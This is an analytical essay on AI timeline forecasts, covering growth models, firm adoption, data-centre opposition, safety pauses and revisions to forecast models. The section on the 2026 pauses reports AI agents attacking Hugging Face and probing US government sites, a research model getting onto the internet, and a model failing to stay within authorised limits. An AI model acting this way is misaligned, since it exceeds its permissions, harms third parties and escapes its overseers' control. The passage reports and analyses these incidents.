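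The feedback loops most likely to sustain an acceleration in AI progress are probably also the slowest. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining one by itself, better chip designs and manufacturing technology 65%, and the production of more chips 80%. But an advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so someone who relies on the chip-production loop can be fairly confident of an eventual acceleration and still not expect much of it before the mid-2030s.

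### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies most estimates of software acceleration, expects far slower growth. He describes production as a chain of weak links, in which one failure can ruin everything else, as when a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Some links still depend on humans. For example, a computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late.

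Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much automation contributed to growth in important sectors of the US economy. About half of past growth came from automation, according to a summary of their talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Most of the benefit came after a machine had taken over a task, because machines improve faster than people. On individual tasks, they improved faster by at least 3 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

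If a machine starts out as productive as the person it replaces and gains 3% a year on them, it is about twice as productive after 23 years and about 20 times as productive after a century. The benefits of automation then take decades to build up, unlike in the model where automated tasks become free at once.

AI could easily exceed that rate, because the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. The historical gap seems a better guide to robots and other physical equipment than to AI that runs on a computer. Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. AI has so far advanced fastest on tasks where a program can check the results, so firms may automate tasks in a different order.

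Their model's forecasts vary widely with these inputs. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The 4% gain amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, which assumes progress in every task like that of computer chips. If growth climbed steadily from 2% to 13%, it would pass 5% in the early 2030s, before Barnett's median date and more than 20 years before Erdil's.

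Weak links imply slow growth only if automation is also slow. Both camps accept that different kinds of work are hard to substitute for one another, and both expect growth to explode if machines eventually do everything. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, AI does not take over most tasks within a few decades and quickly make them cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu reject the premise that people will keep a large share of essential tasks for that long. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes the difference from Jones mainly to earlier automation.

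This question is separate from when AI becomes capable, as Erdil's forecasts show. He helped write the case for explosive growth, yet his median date for 5% growth is around 2055 to 2060. He expects AI to transform the economy once it can do most work, but he thinks such AI is decades away.

### Growth milestones and capability milestones

Cost disease directly delays only the milestones that depend on economic output. AI could replace every programmer and AI researcher while the need for human nurses, builders and teachers held economic growth to 2%. Jones and Tonetti's argument therefore does not rule out a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

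Erdil's milestone is a less obvious case, because he measures the automation of remote work by AI revenue. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, people spend a smaller share of their income on those that become cheaper. Suppose remote jobs account for 46% of spending, which is their share of US wages, and AI makes remote work ten times cheaper relative to other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, remote work's share of spending falls to 21%. AI revenue might then be far below Erdil's threshold even if AI did all remote work.

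Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth is a poor guide even for people who care mainly about AI's consequences. He wants to forecast the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That could happen years before growth rises. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might still help a political faction take power. Speeding up the world economy also requires new products, factories and robots, which take time.

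As a historical precedent, Kokotajlo notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He acknowledges that one analogy is weak evidence and that the point of no return could come after growth accelerates. Jones, on the other side of the debate, gives Kokotajlo's argument some support. He notes that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its dangers, since a bad actor needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

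If Kokotajlo is right, ordinary growth figures are weak evidence against short timelines. He says people have told him that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should imply nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below 8%, but on his view this should barely change anyone's estimate for 2032, because AI may gain the capabilities that drive growth only shortly before growth speeds up.

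The best reply is that a slowly growing economy can't pay for ever more compute, so AI capabilities also improve more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their model but point out that its "output" can be one company's revenue instead of a country's GDP. An AI company that sells more can buy more chips even if the national economy hardly changes.

The AI Futures Project's revenue formula can be used to estimate the strength of the company-level loop. Tenfold more training compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a 15-point gain has gone with tenfold more revenue, which can pay for tenfold more compute. On those figures, the loop just sustains itself. At Anthropic's more recent rate of tenfold revenue growth per 22 points or so, a 15-point gain brings in only 4.8 times the revenue, so each round is weaker than the last. Even this may overstate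 the effect of capability, because some of the revenue growth came from customers getting used to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only about 0.09% of world output, so it could grow a hundredfold before the size of the economy became the limit.

Investment will reach that limit sooner. If spending by the four largest companies kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach 5% of world output in about four years, and after that it could grow only about as fast as the economy. The next table shows how long a further thousandfold increase in yearly compute purchases would take if each year a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute as the year before.

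| Growth of the world economy | Growth of compute purchases | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.44-fold a year | 19 years |
| 10% a year | 1.54-fold a year | 16 years |
| 30% a year | 1.82-fold a year | 11 to 12 years |

Slow growth can therefore delay capability by several years, but only in forecasts that put the milestone after about 2030. It makes almost no difference to a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In forecasts like Erdil's, slow growth adds to the delay from slower compute growth. Explosive growth would remove part of that delay only if broad automation had already begun.

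### The bet on 6% growth

The fourth bet in *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* is on three straight years of 6% growth in GDP per head in a G7 country. Rich countries have managed this before in unusual circumstances, the United States during the Second World War and Japan while it was catching up in the 1960s. No G7 country came close in 2025, so the earliest three-year run that could realistically decide the bet is 2027 to 2029.

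Growth of 6% a year raises output by 19% over three years. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, AI could produce that much growth by taking over about 8% of all tasks, provided those tasks became free to perform and the workers who did them moved to other jobs. So short-timeline forecasts of such growth could be right without robots, and long before AI could do everything.

The next table shows the average yearly growth from automation alone if AI takes over all remote work at a steady pace within ten years. It uses remote jobs' share of US wages, 46%, as their share of tasks.

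| Elasticity | Workers stay put | Workers move to other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 8% |

Three of the four cases exceed 6%. If the same automation takes 20 years, only the most favourable one does, at about 6.4%. The bet therefore tests how quickly firms adopt AI and how easily people change jobs as much as cost disease. A win for the short-timelines side would be strong evidence against Ramani and Wang's argument. If growth is still at 2% in 2030, it will be hard to tell whether the remaining human tasks are holding the economy back or whether AI hasn't taken over many tasks yet.

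Wages and prices could help distinguish those explanations earlier. If cost disease is the reason, remote services should become much cheaper, and more spending should go to work AI can't do, such as nursing and construction. Pay for that work should rise until enough people have moved into it. If relative prices hardly change, AI probably hasn't automated enough for the remaining tasks to matter.

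## Adoption, regulation and deliberate slowdowns

AI may be able to do a task years before it takes the task over. Cunningham and colleagues make this distinction for AI research, which they call automatable once AI can do it as well and as cheaply as people, even if companies still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. This "friction" has several sources, which affect different milestones, but forecasts often make a single allowance for it.

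| Source of delay | Superhuman AI Researcher | Full automation of remote work | Growth above 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms are slow to use AI | Very little | Years | Years |
| Rules limit what AI may do | Very little | Years in some professions | Years in some sectors |
| Local opposition blocks data centres | Little before 2028 | Months, or longer once compute growth slows | Months, or longer once compute growth slows |
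| Developers or governments slow development | About as long as the slowdown | Up to the length of the slowdown | Up to the length of the slowdown |

### How quickly firms use AI

AI companies are the first users of their own models, so slow adoption elsewhere can delay a Superhuman AI Researcher only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for compute. But Erdil's milestone and faster economic growth both require other firms to hand work over to AI.

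Most US firms do not yet use AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share that said they use it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If adoption follows an S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor in each period, here about 1.29 every eight months. Half of US firms would then use AI by about the end of 2029, and nine in ten by about 2035. Using AI for some tasks is also far short of letting it do whole jobs.

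McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax was still only 37%.

Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of their firms used AI, far more than in the Census data, probably because the surveys differ in their questions and in the sizes of firms they cover. But the executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Most of 2026's growth in AI revenue came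 after this survey, so they might give higher numbers now.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and that the last takes decades. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and workflows. Where mistakes are dangerous, firms and regulators have good reason to go slowly. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

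The usual reply is that people have adopted AI unusually fast. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users less than three years after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that user counts don't measure how much people use a tool. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Revenue is better evidence of fast uptake, because business customers mostly pay for the amount they use. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which is hard to reconcile with adoption taking decades. But much of that revenue comes from coding, where a firm can start using an agent in an afternoon without anyone's permission. Adoption seems likely to take a few years in software and considerably longer in regulated work, and Erdil's milestone includes both kinds of work.

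Forecasters can easily count the delay from slow adoption twice. Revenue grows only as fast as customers buy, so a forecast that extrapolates revenue already includes the delay, while one that extrapolates benchmarks needs it added. If AI could do all remote work in 2032 and firms took five years to hand it over, extrapolating revenue should give 2037, while extrapolating benchmarks gives 2032 and the forecaster has to add the five years.

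### Opposition to data centres

Americans have quickly turned against data centres. In an August 2026 poll, 75% said they would oppose one near their home, whereas a year earlier they were roughly evenly split (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports 173 new local moratoriums in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025.

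The amount of construction this has stopped is harder to measure because research groups count different things. Data Center Watch includes delayed projects in both *Q1 2026* and its figures for the next quarter, which appear in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Relae, whose figures appear in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), and Heatmap Pro, the source for Random Lengths News, count only projects that stopped.

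| 2026 quarter | Counted by | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| April–June | Data Center Watch | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| July–September | Relae | 16 stopped | $64 billion |
| July–September | Heatmap Pro | Not given | $130 billion |

Two groups' figures for the same quarter differ by a factor of two, partly because about 40% of projects never disclose their cost. Relae counted seven cancellations a year earlier, so the number has clearly risen.

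These sums aren't directly comparable to the roughly $740 billion that the four largest technology companies are investing in 2026, because a cancelled project would have spent its money over several years, and its developer may build elsewhere. Many proposals were also never likely to go ahead. In Texas, requests to connect to the grid total 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. The state's regulator expects much of the requested demand never to arrive, according to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

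Texas also shows how quickly politics can interrupt construction and how quickly work can resume. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of new grid connections for data centres until the state had audited them. On September 21, he extended the pause to environmental permits (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Regulators resumed work on the permits about eight weeks later, in mid-November, and issued one of the first to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

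The audit's findings were due on December 10, so the pause on grid connections seemed likely to last at least four months. The pause could return in some form. Abbott lost his re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

Developers are still building data centres quickly. Davis and Olson cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the United States may add more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, nearly half of which is already at an advanced stage of construction. New York's pause on environmental permits has delayed almost one gigawatt. Companies can also avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power, as Microsoft plans to do at one Texas site.

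The effect on timelines depends on how fast compute would otherwise grow. If opposition permanently removed a share *x* of the compute that companies would have had, and compute grew by a factor *g* each year, the delay in years would be

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-x)\right)}{\ln g}$$

Losing a quarter of the compute delays the milestone by about four months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year and ten months if it grows 1.4-fold. Losing half delays it by nine months and two years, respectively. Local opposition therefore matters much more to forecasts that place the milestone in the 2030s, after growth has slowed, than to those that place it in 2027. So far, local opposition has probably removed well under a quarter of the compute.

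*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* includes a bet on these obstacles. The short-timelines side wins only if backlogs for American data centres fall below six months by 2027 and export controls on chips stay as strict as in 2024. The first condition looks very unlikely to hold, because audits add months in the state with the longest queue.

### The pauses of 2026

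Until 2026, a company pausing its own AI development for safety was mostly hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic then held back training or releases at least five times between them.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, in summer | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
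| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, in September | At most 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Main training run of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI paused training in the summer after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. It paused training again in September after a research model got onto the internet through a configuration error. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters reported in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 within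 about two months of the date planned for 6.1, so customers waited only briefly for a newer model.

No incident prompted Anthropic to delay its next training run. Amodei writes that the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Smaller experiments continued, and the company may extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when training starts. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in its stock-market filing, where false statements carry legal risk.

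None of this moves a median date by much. A single pause delays later milestones by at most roughly its own length, and by less if research continues during it. Holding back a release slows AI research even less, because the developer's staff can still use the model. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in March, while it was unavailable to the public.

A smaller measure, waiting before using a new model to improve the next one, could matter more because it applies to every new model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This would add to the delay from retraining each model. It would probably slow an acceleration without stopping it, because the previous model could keep doing research during the wait. Companies could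 also partly avoid the rule by releasing many small updates that each fall below the law's threshold. The waits would mostly delay milestones after a Superhuman AI Researcher, because AI would be doing most of the research by then.

### Pressure to continue

Competition limits how long any company can pause alone. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wrote in October that Anthropic probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back. OpenAI also says its September pause weakened its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally.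 The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

Companies might agree to slow down together, but competition law could treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The remaining option is legislation, which Amodei, Altman and other AI executives have requested with growing urgency since September. On November 30, Amodei proposed letting the government block training runs or releases, and OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

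The US government has shown little interest in a slowdown. After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). His adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws, only a voluntary accord, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026). The companies also have investors to satisfy. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, 11 days before Amodei's second essay.

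More pauses of a few weeks seem likely, and OpenAI expects to need them. A legally required delay of a few months is possible but would require US policymakers to change their minds or a worse incident to occur. A slowdown of several years would almost certainly require an agreement with China, because the American lead is too short for the US to slow down alone for that long.

### Forecasts with and without a slowdown

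The people with some of the shortest timelines want an agreement to slow AI development. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If governments took his advice, there would be no Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but this would not make his forecast wrong, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

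This choice makes the forecast a cleaner statement about technology, and more useful to anyone deciding whether to slow down. It also means that a reader who wants a date for the actual world has to add their own views on politics. Let *F*(*t*) be the conditional forecast, the chance of reaching the milestone by time *t* without a slowdown. If a slowdown of length *dᵢ* has probability *pᵢ*, the unconditional chance is

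$$P(t) = \sum_i p_i\,F(t-d_i)$$

Suppose a forecaster sees no chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2027, and a conditional chance of 50% by the end of 2027, 70% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2029, 85% by the end of 2030 and 95% by the end of 2036. These percentages are invented, but the 50% figure is roughly in line with the November forecasts.

| Belief about slowdowns | Median date |
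|---|---|
| None | End of 2027 |
| Certain delay of three months | Spring 2028 |
| 60% none, 25% one year, 15% five years | Autumn 2028 |
| 40% none, 20% one year, 40% ten years | End of 2030 |
| 45% none, 55% ten years | Spring 2037 |

Delays like those of 2026 hardly change the median forecast, and even a substantial chance of a long halt adds only a few years to it. The median rises sharply once a long halt becomes more likely than not. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's view of the technology therefore can't reach Erdil's 2045 forecast by adding ordinary delays, or even a moderate chance of an international treaty.

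The formula assumes that slowdowns are equally likely however fast AI improves. But fast progress probably causes slowdowns, since dangerous abilities led to most of the pauses in 2026, so slowdowns probably reduce the chance of very early dates more than a simple average suggests. Suppose the chance of a slowdown of at least a year is 60% if AI would otherwise reach the milestone in 2027, and 20% if it would take longer. The average is still 40%, as in the third row of the table, but the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 is 20% (0.5 × 0.4) instead of 30%.

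### The bet on a six-month delay

The fifth bet in *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* is on whether one of the top three AI companies will publicly delay a frontier model by six months or more for safety reasons by January 2028. By early December 2026, none had clearly done so. The closest case was Mythos, which was delayed by about four months. Anthropic's next training run would have to slip from November to May to qualify.

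Counting GPT-6.1 Astra as a delayed model would use the word "delay" too loosely, because OpenAI dropped that version and soon released a newer one. Still, if OpenAI never releases Astra, a literal reader could say in April 2027 that the company had delayed a frontier model by six months for safety reasons.

There is one real precedent for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. Anthropic was then a small company with no product to defend, and a six-month delay would hurt it far more today. With 13 months left, the bet looks slightly more likely to fail than succeed.

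A six-month delay would support long timelines less strongly than the post suggests. A company would be most likely to hold a model back that long if the model were alarmingly capable, which is what forecasters with short timelines expect. The company could also keep using the model internally to build the next one. A six-month halt to training would be much stronger evidence of slower progress than a six-month delay in release, but the wording of the bet doesn't distinguish between them.

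## How each assumption moves the median date

An assumption can move one milestone by decades and barely affect another. If AI services sell poorly, for example, full automation of remote work could slip by many years while AI companies keep automating their own programming. The next table gives a rough judgement of how far a median date moves when a forecaster swaps a short-timelines view of one assumption for a long-timelines view. Small means less than a year, moderate one to five years, and large more than five.

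| Assumption | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | Full automation of remote work | Growth above 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the trend speeds up, holds steady or slows | Large | Large | Large | Large |
| Compute growth after 2028 | Small for dates before 2029, larger after | Small for dates before 2029, larger after | Large | Large |
| Research speed-up from AI that still works alongside people | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
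| Software-only acceleration | Small | Moderate | Large | Large |
| Economic value per unit of compute | Small | Small | Large | Large |
| Tasks left to humans | Small | Small | Moderate | Large |
| Slow adoption and regulation | Small | Small | Moderate | Moderate |
| Deliberate slowdown | Up to its own length | Up to its own length | Up to its own length | Up to its own length |

Software-only acceleration hardly moves the median date for the Automated Coder milestone. The feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, stays weak until AI does most of that research, and AI can't do that before it can write the code. The loop mainly determines how long later milestones take to follow.

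That later wait can be harder to predict than the first milestone. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* considers the gap between AGI and an AI that, given its own labs and factories, could make a century of technological progress in a year. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under two years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under 50. Someone with those beliefs who knew the exact date of AGI could still be uncertain by decades about when the more powerful AI would arrive.

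### Eight doublings or twelve

A small model with invented numbers shows how two of these disagreements interact. Suppose AI reaches a milestone after its 80% time horizon has doubled either 8 or 12 more times. Starting from four hours, 8 doublings give about half a working year and 12 give about eight working years. The first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, so *n* doublings take

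$$t_n = 4 \cdot \frac{1-q^{\,n}}{1-q} \text{ months}$$

or simply 4*n* months when *q* is 1. The dates in the table count from the start of 2027.

| Each later doubling takes | 8 doublings | 12 doublings | Extra wait for the last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 23 months (late 2028) | 29 months (spring 2029) | 6 months |
| The same time | 32 months (autumn 2029) | 48 months (end of 2030) | 16 months |
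| 10% more time | 46 months (late 2030) | 86 months (early 2034) | 40 months |

The required level affects the date less if progress accelerates than if it slows. The last four doublings are a 16-fold difference in what AI must be able to do. An error of that size in the required level moves the date by six months for a forecaster who expects acceleration, and by more than three years for one who expects slowdown.

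The shape of the curve also matters more for distant milestones. The gap between the top and bottom rows is about two years at 8 doublings and almost five at 12. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly forecasts at most a slight bend in the time-horizon trend over two years but a bigger effect in the longer term.

Changing the first doubling time changes every wait by the same proportion. If it is three months instead of four, the shortest wait falls by 6 months and the longest by 21.

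### The stages of the AI Futures Model

Real models have to include what would make doublings faster or slower. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this in three stages that all use the same equations.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the December 2025 version, forecasters extended METR's time horizons and guessed which horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model converted that guess into the effective compute required, then simulated how quickly a leading company would get there. Slower growth in chips or staff slows progress, and AI's help with research speeds it up. Forecasters can also assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

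In the second stage, AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. This stage is shorter if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, if its taste improves quickly, and if a shortage of compute doesn't delay experiments.

The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, which the model defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The main uncertainty is whether better taste can, on its own, make each doubling of research uplift faster than the last. With Lifland's median inputs it can't, and each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. But his inputs are uncertain, and in 38% of simulations the doublings do get faster. The company's compute also keeps growing in the model. The third stage therefore takes months in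 some simulations, while in others the acceleration fades and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more chips.

Because the stages share inputs, progress tends to be faster after coding is automated if that happens early. AI 2027's older model assumed that each doubling of uplift would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Only 17% of the new model's simulations accelerate at least that strongly, compared with 35% of those that automate coding very early, in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure this correlation is right. If AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and he thinks progress might be extremely fast once their methods cross the threshold.

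### A five-year revision

The December model moved the group's central date three to five years later, mostly without new evidence. The comparison uses AI 2027's superhuman coder milestone, which is somewhat harder than the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder is as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its current best one and working 30 times as fast. With median inputs, the old model predicted this milestone for January 2027 if successive horizon doublings get easier and for September 2028 if they don't. The new model predicts it for December 2031.

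AI Futures Project breaks down the full five years between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of several inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Research needs experimental compute as well as labour | About 1 year |

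The two-year item includes a conceptual mistake. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, which didn't account for ideas getting harder to find. In the Jones model with a return to research of 1, permanently doubling research effort speeds up progress at first, but growth then falls back to its old rate, leaving efficiency only twice as high as it would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples every year, that is a lead of less than eight months, however long the extra effort continues.

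The old model also overestimated the uplift from intermediate AI systems. Half of the overestimate came from a bug, and the rest came from a more optimistic way of interpolating between present AI and the superhuman coder.

By contrast, disappointing growth in the 80% time horizon added only 0.6 years. This record is a good reason to treat any single model's date as uncertain by several years, even when its builders are careful. Lifland did so in April 2025. He put his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he feared the model contained unknown mistakes, which it did.

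The new model's date still depended heavily on the bend in the horizon trend. When Kokotajlo replaced the bend with a steady exponential and kept his other inputs, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the input controlling the bend could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

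### A model with eight inputs

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to carry that much weight. He built a smaller model with 8 inputs instead of the original's 33. It has two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{E}{CS}\right)^{v}}$$

*S* is software efficiency, *C* is compute and *L* is the number of human researchers. AI can do a share *f* of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the effort on each remaining task by 1/(1 − *f*). *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set the returns to labour and compute, *β* sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

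Kwa conservatively assumed that AI never automates all AI research, that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, and that nothing makes the trend in time horizons bend upward. Even so, in the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032.

Only two inputs, *β* and *v*, shift that date much. Kwa's range for *v* implies that going from 50% to 99% automation requires between a thousandfold and a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year, roughly the model's rate for early 2026, that increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

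In Kwa's model, the relative importance of labour and compute hardly matters because both grow quickly. The model is therefore no evidence about what would happen if hardware were fixed.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Raising *β* to 0.9 moves the predicted date only to 2034. Slower automation moves it to 2036 only if AI needs more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency to go from automating 50% of the tasks to automating 73%. He thinks a later date would require pessimistic values for both.

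The early-2030s date survives large simplifications, which counts in its favour. But Kwa took his inputs from other timeline models and from asking around, so shared inputs explain part of the agreement. His "wall" includes a sharp slowdown in compute and staff around 2030 with no new way to improve AI, which is close to what forecasters with long timelines expect. He also says nobody can properly test the model on the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

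### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo changed two inputs to his forecast, and his published median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A short calculation roughly reproduces the change. Late 2029 was about 47 months after the December forecast, or 8.5 doublings at his old doubling time of 5.5 months. According to the AI Futures Project, he cut the doubling time to four months, which brings the end of those doublings forward to autumn 2028. He also cut the required 80% horizon from three working years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months, and gives spring 2028.

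Lifland changed only the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The same calculation gives about the end of 2030, so the new time-horizon data probably account for the remaining half-year.

In August the AI Futures Project switched its main method from time horizons to coding uplift and allowed for the time needed to retrain models, but its median dates moved only slightly earlier. Allowing for retraining slows the third stage but has little effect on the first.

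The November revision went the other way. METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic mattered more than the model's structure, and it moved Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher by about three years. The two largest revisions, in December and November, were both about how much AI speeds up AI research.

The AI Futures Project has a longer record, going back to 2021, of Lifland's median date for AGI, which he now defines as AI that matches top experts.

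| Date of forecast | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Starting point; he suspected that people in AI favour short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Models beat his forecasts on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of his own model, and high scores on a research-engineering test |
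| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

He made the early revisions in response to data, but much of the change from late 2024 to late 2025 came from his own models. Kokotajlo's median fell even faster at first, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020. This drop came before ChatGPT, so he was persuaded mostly by argument and early results with language models rather than by the trends that forecasters now extrapolate.

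Forecasters can also revise a forecast by comparing events with a detailed scenario. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's group judged that reality was moving about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted, and in August it raised the figure to 70–90%. The newsletter Second Thoughts published an objection to the 65% figure. By the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of software research, arguably the most important part of the forecast, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The reply was that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and that the 17% figure was low mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting date. This explains the low figure but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a smaller initial speed-up also means a weaker feedback loop. METR's November report has since made the objection less pressing.

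### Erdil's step from eight years to twenty

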